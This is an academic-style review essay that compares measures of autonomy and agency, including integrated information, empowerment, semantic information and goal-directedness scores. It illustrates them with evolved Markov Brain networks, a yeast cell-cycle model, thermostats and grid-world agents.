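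Observation can also miss a real influence. Suppose a coin toss sets two units, X and Y, to the same value, and a third unit, Z, lights only when X and Y differ. Z never lights, so no record could show that it depends on the coin. But if the experimenter holds Y fixed and sets the coin, the coin determines Z and the flow is 1 bit.

In a third example, X and Y again always agree and Z copies X. If X and Y disagreed, Z would still copy X in one version and toss a coin in the other. The two versions produce identical records, but the flow from X to Z with Y held fixed is 1 bit in the first and 0.31 bits in the second. An observer might object that this difference depends entirely on how Z would react to a situation that never arises. That reaction is irrelevant to a forecast of what Z will do, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how much control X has.

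Researchers who favour intervention have not agreed on a measure. Janzing and colleagues argue that both information flow and transfer entropy fail simple requirements for a measure of causal strength. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* proposes a revised version of information flow that has its own chain rule.

### Networks that evolved to follow a path

Albantakis compared the two approaches on small evolved networks called Markov Brains. Each has four or five sensors, up to four hidden units and three motors, all either on or off. Evolution determines the wiring and how each unit combines its inputs, so separate runs can produce different designs for the same task.

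The agent had to steer along a marked path with 45-degree turns. Its sensors reported whether it was on the path, off it or at a turn, and which symbol marked the turn. A network earned a point for each location it visited on the path, lost a quarter of a point for each step off it, and had any time left over at the goal added to its score.

The experiment had three conditions, each with 50 independent runs. In the simplest, one symbol always meant left and the other right, so the networks did not need to remember anything. In the second, the meanings of the two symbols were random in each trial, so a network had to work out the code and store it. The third used four symbols with random meanings. However, some networks in the memory conditions found slower ways to finish without storing the code.

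Albantakis took one network from the last generation of each run and kept those that completed every path. All 50 networks did so in the simplest condition, 31 did with two random symbols, and 16 did with four. These 97 networks also completed two paths that were not used during evolution.

Albantakis calculated the observed autonomy score A with the last four sensor readings in place of the environment. The networks are deterministic, so the score is the uncertainty about a network's next state that remains once those readings are known. It was close to 0 in the simplest condition and about 1 bit in both memory conditions. One bit is enough to store which of two symbols means left. The networks did not need more for the four-symbol task, because none of them used both of the sensors that distinguish the four symbols, and two used neither.

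Within each condition, the score hardly varied between networks, so it provides a good deal of information about the task but very little about how a particular network solves it.

The interventional version, which sets the units and sensors to every state equally often, varied widely within each condition. Its correlation with the observed score was 0.70 across the 97 networks. Much of that correlation probably arises because both scores were higher in tasks with memory than in tasks without it.

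The two versions of the score can give different results. Suppose two networks each store the code in a pair of memory cells that always agree. In one network each cell keeps its own value, while in the other the second cell copies the first. The observed score is 1 bit for both networks, because the cells only ever hold one of two patterns. If an experimenter sets the cells to all four patterns equally often, the score is 2 bits for the network with independent cells and still 1 bit for the other.

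### Integrated information

Albantakis also measured integrated information, written Φ, which comes from a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed. The calculation starts from the probability of every next state after an experimenter has set the system to each present state. For the system's current state, it works out how each group of units constrains the states just before and just after. Call this set of constraints C. The next step is to cut the connections from one part of the system to the rest and measure how far C changes:

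Φ = min D(C, C_cut)

Φ is the smallest distance D, over all possible cuts, between the constraints with and without the cut. In a chain where A affects B and B affects C, no connection runs back from C, so cutting the connections from C to the others removes nothing and Φ is 0. Φ is 0 for the same reason in any feed-forward network, where signals never return to a unit they came from.

Of the 97 networks, all those without a loop between different hidden units had a Φ of 0. Every network had at least one unit that fed back to itself, but these self-loops don't count. Networks with and without loops between hidden units completed the paths in all three conditions, so the task didn't require integration. Φ showed no clear relationship with the observed measures of informational closure.

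Φ is 0 for two unconnected modules taken together, which gives it one clear advantage over informational closure as a measure of autonomy.

### Actions caused from within

The remaining measure is the share of an action that a network's hidden units caused. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, work through an example from a network that moves left or right to catch or avoid falling blocks. At one step its left motor was off and its right motor was on, so it moved right. For each motor, the method finds the group of earlier unit states whose probability, given the motor's state, rises by the largest factor compared with cutting the link between them. The strength of that cause, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of this factor.

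The left motor was off because one sensor and one hidden unit were on, with a strength of 1.415 bits. The right motor was on because the same sensor was on and two other hidden units were off, with a strength of 0.415 bits. The joint state of the two motors had the second cause too, also with a strength of 0.415 bits. Juel and colleagues divide each strength evenly among the units in the cause, which gives the hidden units 1.26 of the total 2.25 bits, or 56 percent.

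The network's other sensor was connected directly to both motors but contributed nothing at this step. When the network moved right again 17 steps later, that sensor was one of the causes. Neither the wiring diagram nor a log of the movements would show this difference.

Juel and colleagues found that networks with one sensor instead of two relied more on their hidden units, even though the wiring into the motors barely differed. This suggests that the hidden units' share of the credit reflects how much a task depends on memory. Albantakis used a slightly different rule for dividing the credit and found that the share varied widely within every condition and did not correlate with any other measure of autonomy. One network from the simplest condition had a high share, a low interventional A and a Φ of 0, and another had a low share and an intermediate A.

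The mismatch may arise partly because the share covers only the step just before the action, so a hidden unit that merely relays a sensor reading is credited with the action. Juel and colleagues also traced causes back up to 15 steps, stopping early if only sensors remained. This tracing would expose such a relay.

### Does a difference in wiring matter if behaviour is the same?

Albantakis concludes that how a system does something matters for its autonomy, and that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. If so, even an exhaustive examination of a system's performance could not establish its autonomy. An artificial network that matched an animal at every task might still be far less autonomous.

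The 97 networks are imperfect evidence for this. They all completed the paths, but Albantakis reports that they used a variety of strategies, so some of the spread in their scores may come from differences in behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes that doubt with two four-unit systems. In one, each unit turns on if an odd number of the other three are on, with occasional errors. After two steps, the other units' starting states cancel out, and the first unit tends to return to its own starting state. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, also with errors.

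He and colleagues chose the error rates so that, in both systems, the output matches the input 57.8 percent of the time after two steps. Integrated information is 0.28 bits in the looped system and 0 in the chain. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the systems, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 for one system over the other in about 17 trials.

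This pair is a special case of what critics of integrated information theory call the unfolding argument. A feed-forward system with a Φ of 0 can reproduce the input-output behaviour of any system with feedback (*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, 2020), and critics infer that no behavioural test could check the theory's claims about consciousness. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) accepts the equivalence and gives the example of three small systems that all count eight coins but have different internal structures. The theory's supporters conclude that behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness.

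Someone who cares only about behaviour can use the argument to object to Φ as a measure of autonomy. If the looped system and its feed-forward twin respond identically to every input, a score that differs between them describes their wiring, and there is no reason to call one more autonomous. On this view, the observed A has the advantage that it hardly varies among networks that do the same job.

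This reply counts against Φ but much less against intervention in general. Someone who cares about behaviour usually also cares about behaviour in new situations, which a record of ordinary days leaves out. Changing what a thermostat's heater does is an intervention, and the two thermostats' different responses to it are behaviour. So even a strict behaviourist needs more than the record. The remaining dispute is whether internal differences count when no input would reveal them.

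### The cell cycle of yeast

In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) studied a case closer to biology, an existing model of how fission yeast, a single-celled fungus, controls its division. The model has nine proteins, each either present or absent, and steps through the nine states of the cell cycle. A reduced version, called the backbone, has only the connections needed to produce those steps.

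One protein only sends signals, so Marshall and colleagues analysed the other eight. In the full model these formed an integrated whole in all eight states of the cycle for which Φ is defined, with a Φ of 0.431 in the final state. The backbone had a Φ of 0, and its largest integrated part had six proteins, which formed an integrated whole in only three of the eight states. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the full network is causally autonomous and the backbone is not, although both perform the same function.

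Part of this result follows from the wiring. Two of the backbone's proteins no longer send signals to any other, which alone makes Φ zero for the eight together. The two networks also respond differently to disturbances. In the full model, 378 of the 512 possible states lead to the normal end of the cycle, and earlier research had found that the connections missing from the backbone add robustness. An observer could discover this difference by starting both networks from unusual states, without calculating Φ.

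The analysis found that three of the proteins jointly steer the network towards its normal end state, so Marshall and colleagues predict that deleting all three genes would disturb a real cell more than the three separate deletions combined. That result would support the model's wiring, but it would be weaker evidence for Φ, because genes with overlapping jobs can also show joint effects of this kind.

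### An experiment on implementation

A better test would start with pairs of networks like those of He and colleagues, one looped and one feed-forward, that give the same responses. The experimenter would disable internal units one at a time in both, then change the task and let both go on evolving. The two networks should have the same number of units, because extra units could protect a network from damage whatever its wiring. If the looped networks coped better with damage or adapted in fewer generations, implementation would matter for resilience and adaptability, which a behaviourist also values.

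A version that takes less work could use Albantakis's 97 networks, which are publicly available. Researchers could change what the turn symbols mean, let evolution continue, and see whether Φ or the share of actions caused from within predicts how quickly each network recovers. Juel and colleagues give a slight reason to think it might, citing earlier work in which harder tasks, relative to the number of sensors, led to networks with more integration. But this shows only that evolution tends to produce loops under those demands, and networks without loops could still do the path task.

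Interventions on internal states can expose one kind of imitation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) considers a recording that replays the states of an integrated system. Changing an intermediate state of the original system has characteristic effects on what follows, but the same change to the recording does not have those effects.

If twins performed equally well after damage, on new tasks and under further evolution, only their wiring would distinguish them. Whether to call the looped twin more autonomous would then be a question of definition, which no experiment could answer.

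### Why full causal models are rare

Observing a system is easier than intervening on it, as Ay and Polani acknowledge. A complete causal model of a network of on-off units must give the probability of each possible next state from every current state. Eight units have 256 states, but 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If each unit depends on only a few others, an experimenter can work out each unit's rule separately and combine the rules, but this still requires control over every unit's inputs.

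Marshall and colleagues say that few suitable models of living things exist, and theirs covers only a small part of a yeast cell. It leaves out the outer membrane, so it can't show whether the membrane belongs inside the cell's causal boundary. Φ is also slow to compute, because the calculation has to compare every way of cutting the system. The version He and colleagues use has 150 possible cuts for four units and 1,061 for five.

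Failing to record even one unit can leave a system's integrated information highly uncertain. In the four-unit networks of He and colleagues, systems that gave identical recordings of three units could differ in integrated information by up to 1.13 bits, when the largest possible value was 1.21 bits. More recordings of the same three units would not narrow that range.

Integrated information can be hard to measure even with complete access to a system, because its value can jump. The calculation selects the cut that does the least damage per severed connection, but the resulting value is that cut's total damage. When a tiny change in the network changes which cut is selected, the value can shift abruptly. In one network, an arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability lowered integrated information from 1.13 bits to 0.33. A study by He and colleagues found 849 such jumps in 400 random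 networks. Near a jump, even a very accurate model of the mechanism may give the wrong value.

Researchers can often test a narrower claim without a full model of the system. A study by He and colleagues tested such claims in seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. Each claim was that a few attention heads, the components that carry information between words, are enough to carry the answer to a simple question. The researchers replaced those heads' outputs with the outputs from a different prompt and checked whether the answer changed to match. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

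These tests also support Albantakis's observation that systems with equal ability can have different mechanisms. Three models from one family named countries' capitals with at least 99.9 percent accuracy, but one needed two attention heads and the other two needed three each.

Even a complete causal model would leave out whether a system benefits from its influence. For the two controllers of LuValle and colleagues, that depends on the task the experimenters set.

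## Whether influence without a goal counts as agency

Empowerment does not measure whether an object is pursuing a goal, as two experiments designed to detect goals show. In the grid world of Orseau and colleagues, an object on an open square can move to any of four neighbouring squares. If it senses its position, its one-step empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, whether it is running in circles or heading for a balloon. The Bayesian test clearly classes the circling object as a device and the balloon-seeker as an agent.

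Empowerment in this world depends only on the object's position and its sensor. Beside a single wall it is still 2 bits, because a blocked move leaves the object where it was, which is a fourth distinct result. In a corner, two moves are blocked, so there are only three distinct results and empowerment drops to 1.58 bits. If the object senses only the kind of cell ahead of it, as the device description assumes, its empowerment in the middle of an empty floor is 0, because it faces an empty cell after every move.

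The mouse on slippery ice has an empowerment of 0.19 bits over its position. Suppose one such mouse changes direction when experimenters move the cheese, and another always goes left. Both have the same empowerment, but only the first counts as an agent under the causal test.

Abel and colleagues' two-way criterion, which requires both plasticity and empowerment, would exclude the mouse that always goes left, because nothing it senses affects its choice. But it would admit a mouse that usually goes left after a loud noise and right after silence, even if the noise was unrelated to cheese or anything else the mouse needed. Researchers disagree about whether such a system is an agent.

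### The case that two-way influence is enough

Some definitions of an agent don't mention goals. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, quotes a textbook by Russell and Norvig that defines an agent as anything that an observer can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. Physicists use the word more loosely still. According to *Agency in Physics* (2020), the agent that compresses a gas may be a person pushing a piston or the wind driving a mass of air down a mountainside. A system counts as the agent when the physicist leaves its own causes out of the account. Calculating empowerment likewise leaves out whatever normally chooses the actions.

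A stronger argument is that goals are too easy to find. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* points out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and that a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Requiring a goal therefore does not exclude any system until someone decides which goals count.

Jørgensen and colleagues exclude empty goals by requiring that some change elsewhere alter the system's behaviour. This condition is close to plasticity and doesn't mention goals, so a supporter of two-way influence could argue that it does more than the goal to distinguish agents from other systems. A system must also be able to influence the world to pursue goals in it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score for goal-directedness is zero whenever a system's decisions cannot affect what the goal is about.

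These arguments show that a goal alone is not enough for agency, but they don't show that the other conditions are enough. The box with a temperature display and a random buzzer affects its surroundings and is affected by them, yet it has no obvious goal.

### The case for a norm

Barandiaran and colleagues start from the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They derive three conditions for agency. The system must set itself apart from its surroundings as an individual, it must be the active source of the interaction, and the interaction must follow a norm that the system itself generates. They apply the conditions to particular interactions, so the same organism can be an agent in one interaction and not in another.

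| Interaction | Individual | Active source | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it helps the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The tremor is the main case against treating influence alone as agency. The person's body produces the movement, but there is no standard that the movement could meet or miss. A bacterium's search for food has such a standard because it can fail, unlike a planet's motion, which can't fail to follow the laws of nature. The kitten shows that having a norm isn't enough either, because its mother's action keeps its temperature within the limits it needs.

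Barandiaran and colleagues also doubt that statistical measures such as Seth's can identify the active source. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it differ for a split second, and then gravity and air resistance dominate both descents. Energy doesn't identify the active source either, because a gliding bird steers with small wing movements while the wind carries it.

Their alternative is modulation, in which the system temporarily changes the conditions of the interaction. The system S and environment E change at rates dS/dt = F(S,E) and dE/dt = G(S,E), both of which depend on background conditions. A system modulates the interaction if its own state changes one of those conditions. The diver's muscles do this by moving the diver from solid ground into free fall, whereas the same movements away from the edge would only produce a jump.

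The norm must belong to the system, because an observer could otherwise assign one to anything. Barandiaran and colleagues base it on the conditions the system needs to survive. A cell is a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation, so some conditions are bad for the cell regardless of what anyone thinks. An agent is a network of this kind that adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain the network. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes the result as a form of causation in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

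By this standard, neither the ordinary thermostat nor the relearning one is an agent. The set temperature matters to the household, but neither thermostat needs a warm room to keep existing.

Agents also act against their own survival, as people on hunger strike do. The 2009 definition can account for this because it lets other self-sustaining networks, such as patterns of brain activity or social habits, generate norms. But the more kinds of network qualify, the harder it is to say which regular behaviour does not follow a norm.

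### Information that helps a system survive

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the survival norm to define a measure called semantic information, which counts only the information about the environment that helps a system stay in existence. To find it, they scramble the correlations between systems and their surroundings and check whether the systems fare worse.

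Swapping rocks between fields would not make them more likely to crumble within a year, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would be about as intact an hour later as if it had stayed where it was. But birds that remember where they hid food would be more likely to die within a year if someone moved them to random places in the forest.

The calculation needs a measure of how well a system is surviving, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call viability:

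V = −H(S_τ)

Viability is the negative entropy of S_τ, the system's state after a chosen time τ. Negative entropy is used because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange an organism's atoms leave it alive, so an organism whose state is very uncertain is unlikely to be alive. The value of the information is the viability when the match between the system and its environment is intact, minus the viability after that match is scrambled.

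In the worked example, food is in one of five places in a row, all equally likely. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. It moves towards the food and eats as soon as it is at most one place away. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a "death" state of very high entropy, from which it almost never returns.

Scrambling everything gives the agent a random target. It then starves if the food is at one end and the target doesn't lead it that way, which happens in 24 percent of runs (0.4 × 0.6). After five steps, the loss of viability is 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits for each bit of information the agent had.

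Only some of the 2.32 bits contribute to this. If the food is in any of the three middle places, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't need to know which one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore look for the scrambling that removes the most information without reducing viability. Here, this scrambling merges the three middle places and leaves three cases with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The entropy of these cases, 1.37 bits, is the agent's semantic information.

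The value of information can be negative. In a variant of the example, the agent moves away from the food, so its information harms it. Unlike ordinary information scores, the measure distinguishes helpful from harmful information. LuValle and colleagues' two controllers have equal information scores, but if survival depended on success, the value of information would be positive for one and negative for the other.

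The score also distinguishes a system from its environment, which the two-way criterion cannot do. A bacterium has semantic information about the nutrients around it because it needs them, but the nutrient solution has none about the bacterium.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. But information can help a system that does nothing. Suppose a gardener keeps iron tools in a dry shed and an equal number of plastic ones outdoors. Assigning the tools to the two places at random would leave half the iron ones to rust, so the tools have 1 bit of semantic information.

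A second version of the measure avoids this result by starting from the transfer entropy into the system. It scrambles the information the system takes in over time and counts only what helps it survive. The tools take in nothing and score 0. Both thermostats take in 1 bit per step but also score 0, because scrambling that bit still leaves the heater on half the time. The balloon-seeker scores 0 because the balloons never move, so it has no uncertainty about them to resolve, and because it doesn't need them to survive.

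These results depend on how the scientist defines viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this but argue that viability is less arbitrary than a goal, because it applies to any physical system and almost every goal requires an agent to survive. Negative entropy is an imperfect measure of viability, because it does not by itself require a system to remain the same kind of thing. A rhinoceros and a human, for example, both have low entropy.

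### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues connect influence and goals without asking whether the goal matters to the system's survival. For a single choice among n actions, their score for how far a goal improves on random guessing is:

score = max E[log π_β(d|s) − log(1/n)]

Here d is the action and s is what the system observes. The policy π_β gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected benefit), so a higher β means more reliable pursuit of the goal. The average is over the system's actual choices, and the maximum is over β.

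If reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the best fit for the mouse that goes towards visible cheese four times in five is β = ln 2. The two actions then have weights of 2 and 1/2, which give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, and the difference of 0.19 nats is the mouse's score. The empowerment of the mouse on the ice is also 0.19, but in bits, and the match is a coincidence.

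The goal-directedness score requires influence but does not measure how much there is. Suppose a mouse on ice always heads for visible cheese. If it slips one time in four, its empowerment is 0.19 bits and its goal-directedness is 1 bit. If it slips 49 times in 100, its empowerment falls to 0.0003 bits, but its goal-directedness is still 1 bit because the goal still predicts every choice. If it slips exactly half the time, its choice makes no difference and both scores are 0. A mouse that picks its direction by tossing a coin has the same empowerment as the cheese-seeker on the same ice, but its goal-directedness is always 0.

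MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area from one square to four, even for agents that followed the best policy. Reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of a goal because more policies succeed at it. The layout and the wind stayed the same, so empowerment at each square would not have changed.

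The result depends on which goals the test allows. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese and 1 bit for the goal of being on the left. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic system scores the maximum for goals about its own actions, so they advise against scoring a language model on the text it writes. Leaving out such goals also corrects the weathervane's result. The vane can't affect the wind, so it scores 0 for any goal about the wind, whereas the Bayesian test could classify it as an agent that wants to point with the wind.

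The survival score and the prediction score can lead to different conclusions about whether a system is an agent. The balloon-seeker's goal predicts its moves very well, but the balloon-seeker has no semantic information. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably favour the survival score, since the balloon matters only to the people who set up the experiment. Someone who follows Dennett would accept the goal because it helps to predict the behaviour, wherever the goal came from.

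### A condition that can only rule agency out

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan and colleagues take an intermediate position. They argue that the way a system processes information can show that it is not an agent, but never that it is one. They divide systems into three classes according to how the output R depends on the input I:

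Class I: R = αI + noise

Class II: R = T[I] + noise

Class III: R_t = T_t[I_t] + noise, where T_t₊₁ = G(T_t, R_t)

A Class I system only scales its input, so an observer who knew the scale could recover the input, except for the noise. A Class II system can transform the input and use its memory of past inputs, but always by the same rule T. A Class III system changes its rule in response to its own earlier outputs, according to G. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents.

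They illustrate Classes II and III with a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs. They simulated an ordinary memristor and another that adjusted its sensitivity and baseline according to its average past activity. When they raised the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 hertz, the ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant value, while the self-adjusting memristor's sensitivity increased.

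The self-adjusting memristor shows why adaptivity is not sufficient for agency, since the device has no obvious goal beyond keeping its own activity near preset levels. However, Kagan and colleagues say that adaptivity may count as "a minimal expression of agency", which is hard to reconcile with calling it only a necessary condition.

They also classify thermostats inconsistently. They put an on/off thermostat in Class I but a "Bang Bang" thermostat, which also switches fully on and off, in Class II. By their definitions, the on/off thermostat belongs in Class II, because no one can work out the exact temperature from whether the heater is on. In their simulation, an outside signal switches the Class I thermostat regardless of the input, which makes it more like the streetlamp on a timer.

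Of the two thermostats, only the relearning one belongs in Class III, so the condition agrees with the causal test in this case. The condition would also exclude Kolchinsky and Wolpert's food-seeker, which follows a fixed rule, and the frozen Go network, which the Bayesian test would probably count as an agent.

The line between Classes II and III depends on what an observer counts as the rule. The relearning thermostat runs a single program that never changes. If the observer counts that program as the rule, and the thermostat's list and current heating rule as memory, then the thermostat has a fixed rule with memory and belongs in Class II. Any Class III system whose G is fixed can be reclassified in the same way.

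### What the observer has to choose

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a similar point about adaptivity. A fixed policy that maps each input to an action is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the mapping itself must change. The paper argues that a system's boundary, the source of its actions, and its goals also depend on such choices. It calls a set of these choices a reference frame and concludes that any measurement of agency is relative to one.

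Kagan and colleagues reject this conclusion because it would make agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. But a property can be relative and still be a matter of fact. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, yet everyone who uses the same frame gets the same figure. Similarly, it is a fact that only the relearning thermostat adapts when its heater starts to cool the room, and only the decision to call this agency depends on the frame.

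The argument weakens the claim that influence is the more objective test, because an observer who measures influence still has to draw a boundary and decide which variables are actions. The lamp had 1 bit of empowerment or none, depending on whether the observer counted the timer's signal as the streetlamp's action.

The challenge to the norm view is greater, because Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent sets its own boundary and norms. They argue that if an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on without end. This regress is a weak objection to reference frames, which are sets of variables and criteria and don't have to be agents. Barandiaran and colleagues' account of the cell is a better reply, because a cell's processes depend on one another whether or not anyone is watching, which gives an observer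 a good reason to prefer one boundary over another.

The frame argument allows for such reasons. The paper does not specify which frames are best, although it suggests choosing them by how well they predict or explain. It also does not formally define a frame or prove its main claim. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary and timescale that give the most semantic information, but have not yet tried this.

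### What experiments could settle

An experiment could test whether goals help predict behaviour beyond what influence already predicts. Researchers could train some controllers to reach a target and others to follow fixed routes that happen to end there, then match controllers from the two groups that have equal empowerment and plasticity. They would then move the target and see which controllers still reached it. If goal scores from before the move predicted this better than influence scores, a test without goals would be missing something about how systems behave. The balloon-seeker suggests that goal scores would predict better, since its new route when the balloon moves can be predicted from its goal but not from its 2 bits of empowerment.

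A second experiment could compare the two sources of goals. Researchers could measure semantic information and goal-directedness in simulated organisms that must find food to survive, then supply the food automatically and let evolution continue. If the organisms kept seeking food, their goal-directedness would stay high while their semantic information fell. That would show how far a goal can outlast the need that produced it, and so how much it matters whether a norm must come from survival.

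No experiment can show whether a tremor, or a mouse that responds to irrelevant noises, should be called an agent, because researchers could agree on every score and prediction and still use the word differently. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) leaves less room for such disagreement by naming three conditions separately. A system is autonomous if it can renew the constraints that hold it together, goal-directed if its upkeep favours survival, and an agent if it itself adjusts, in anticipation, how it interacts with its environment. On these definitions, neither influence nor a goal is enough for agency, though other researchers may reject the definitions.
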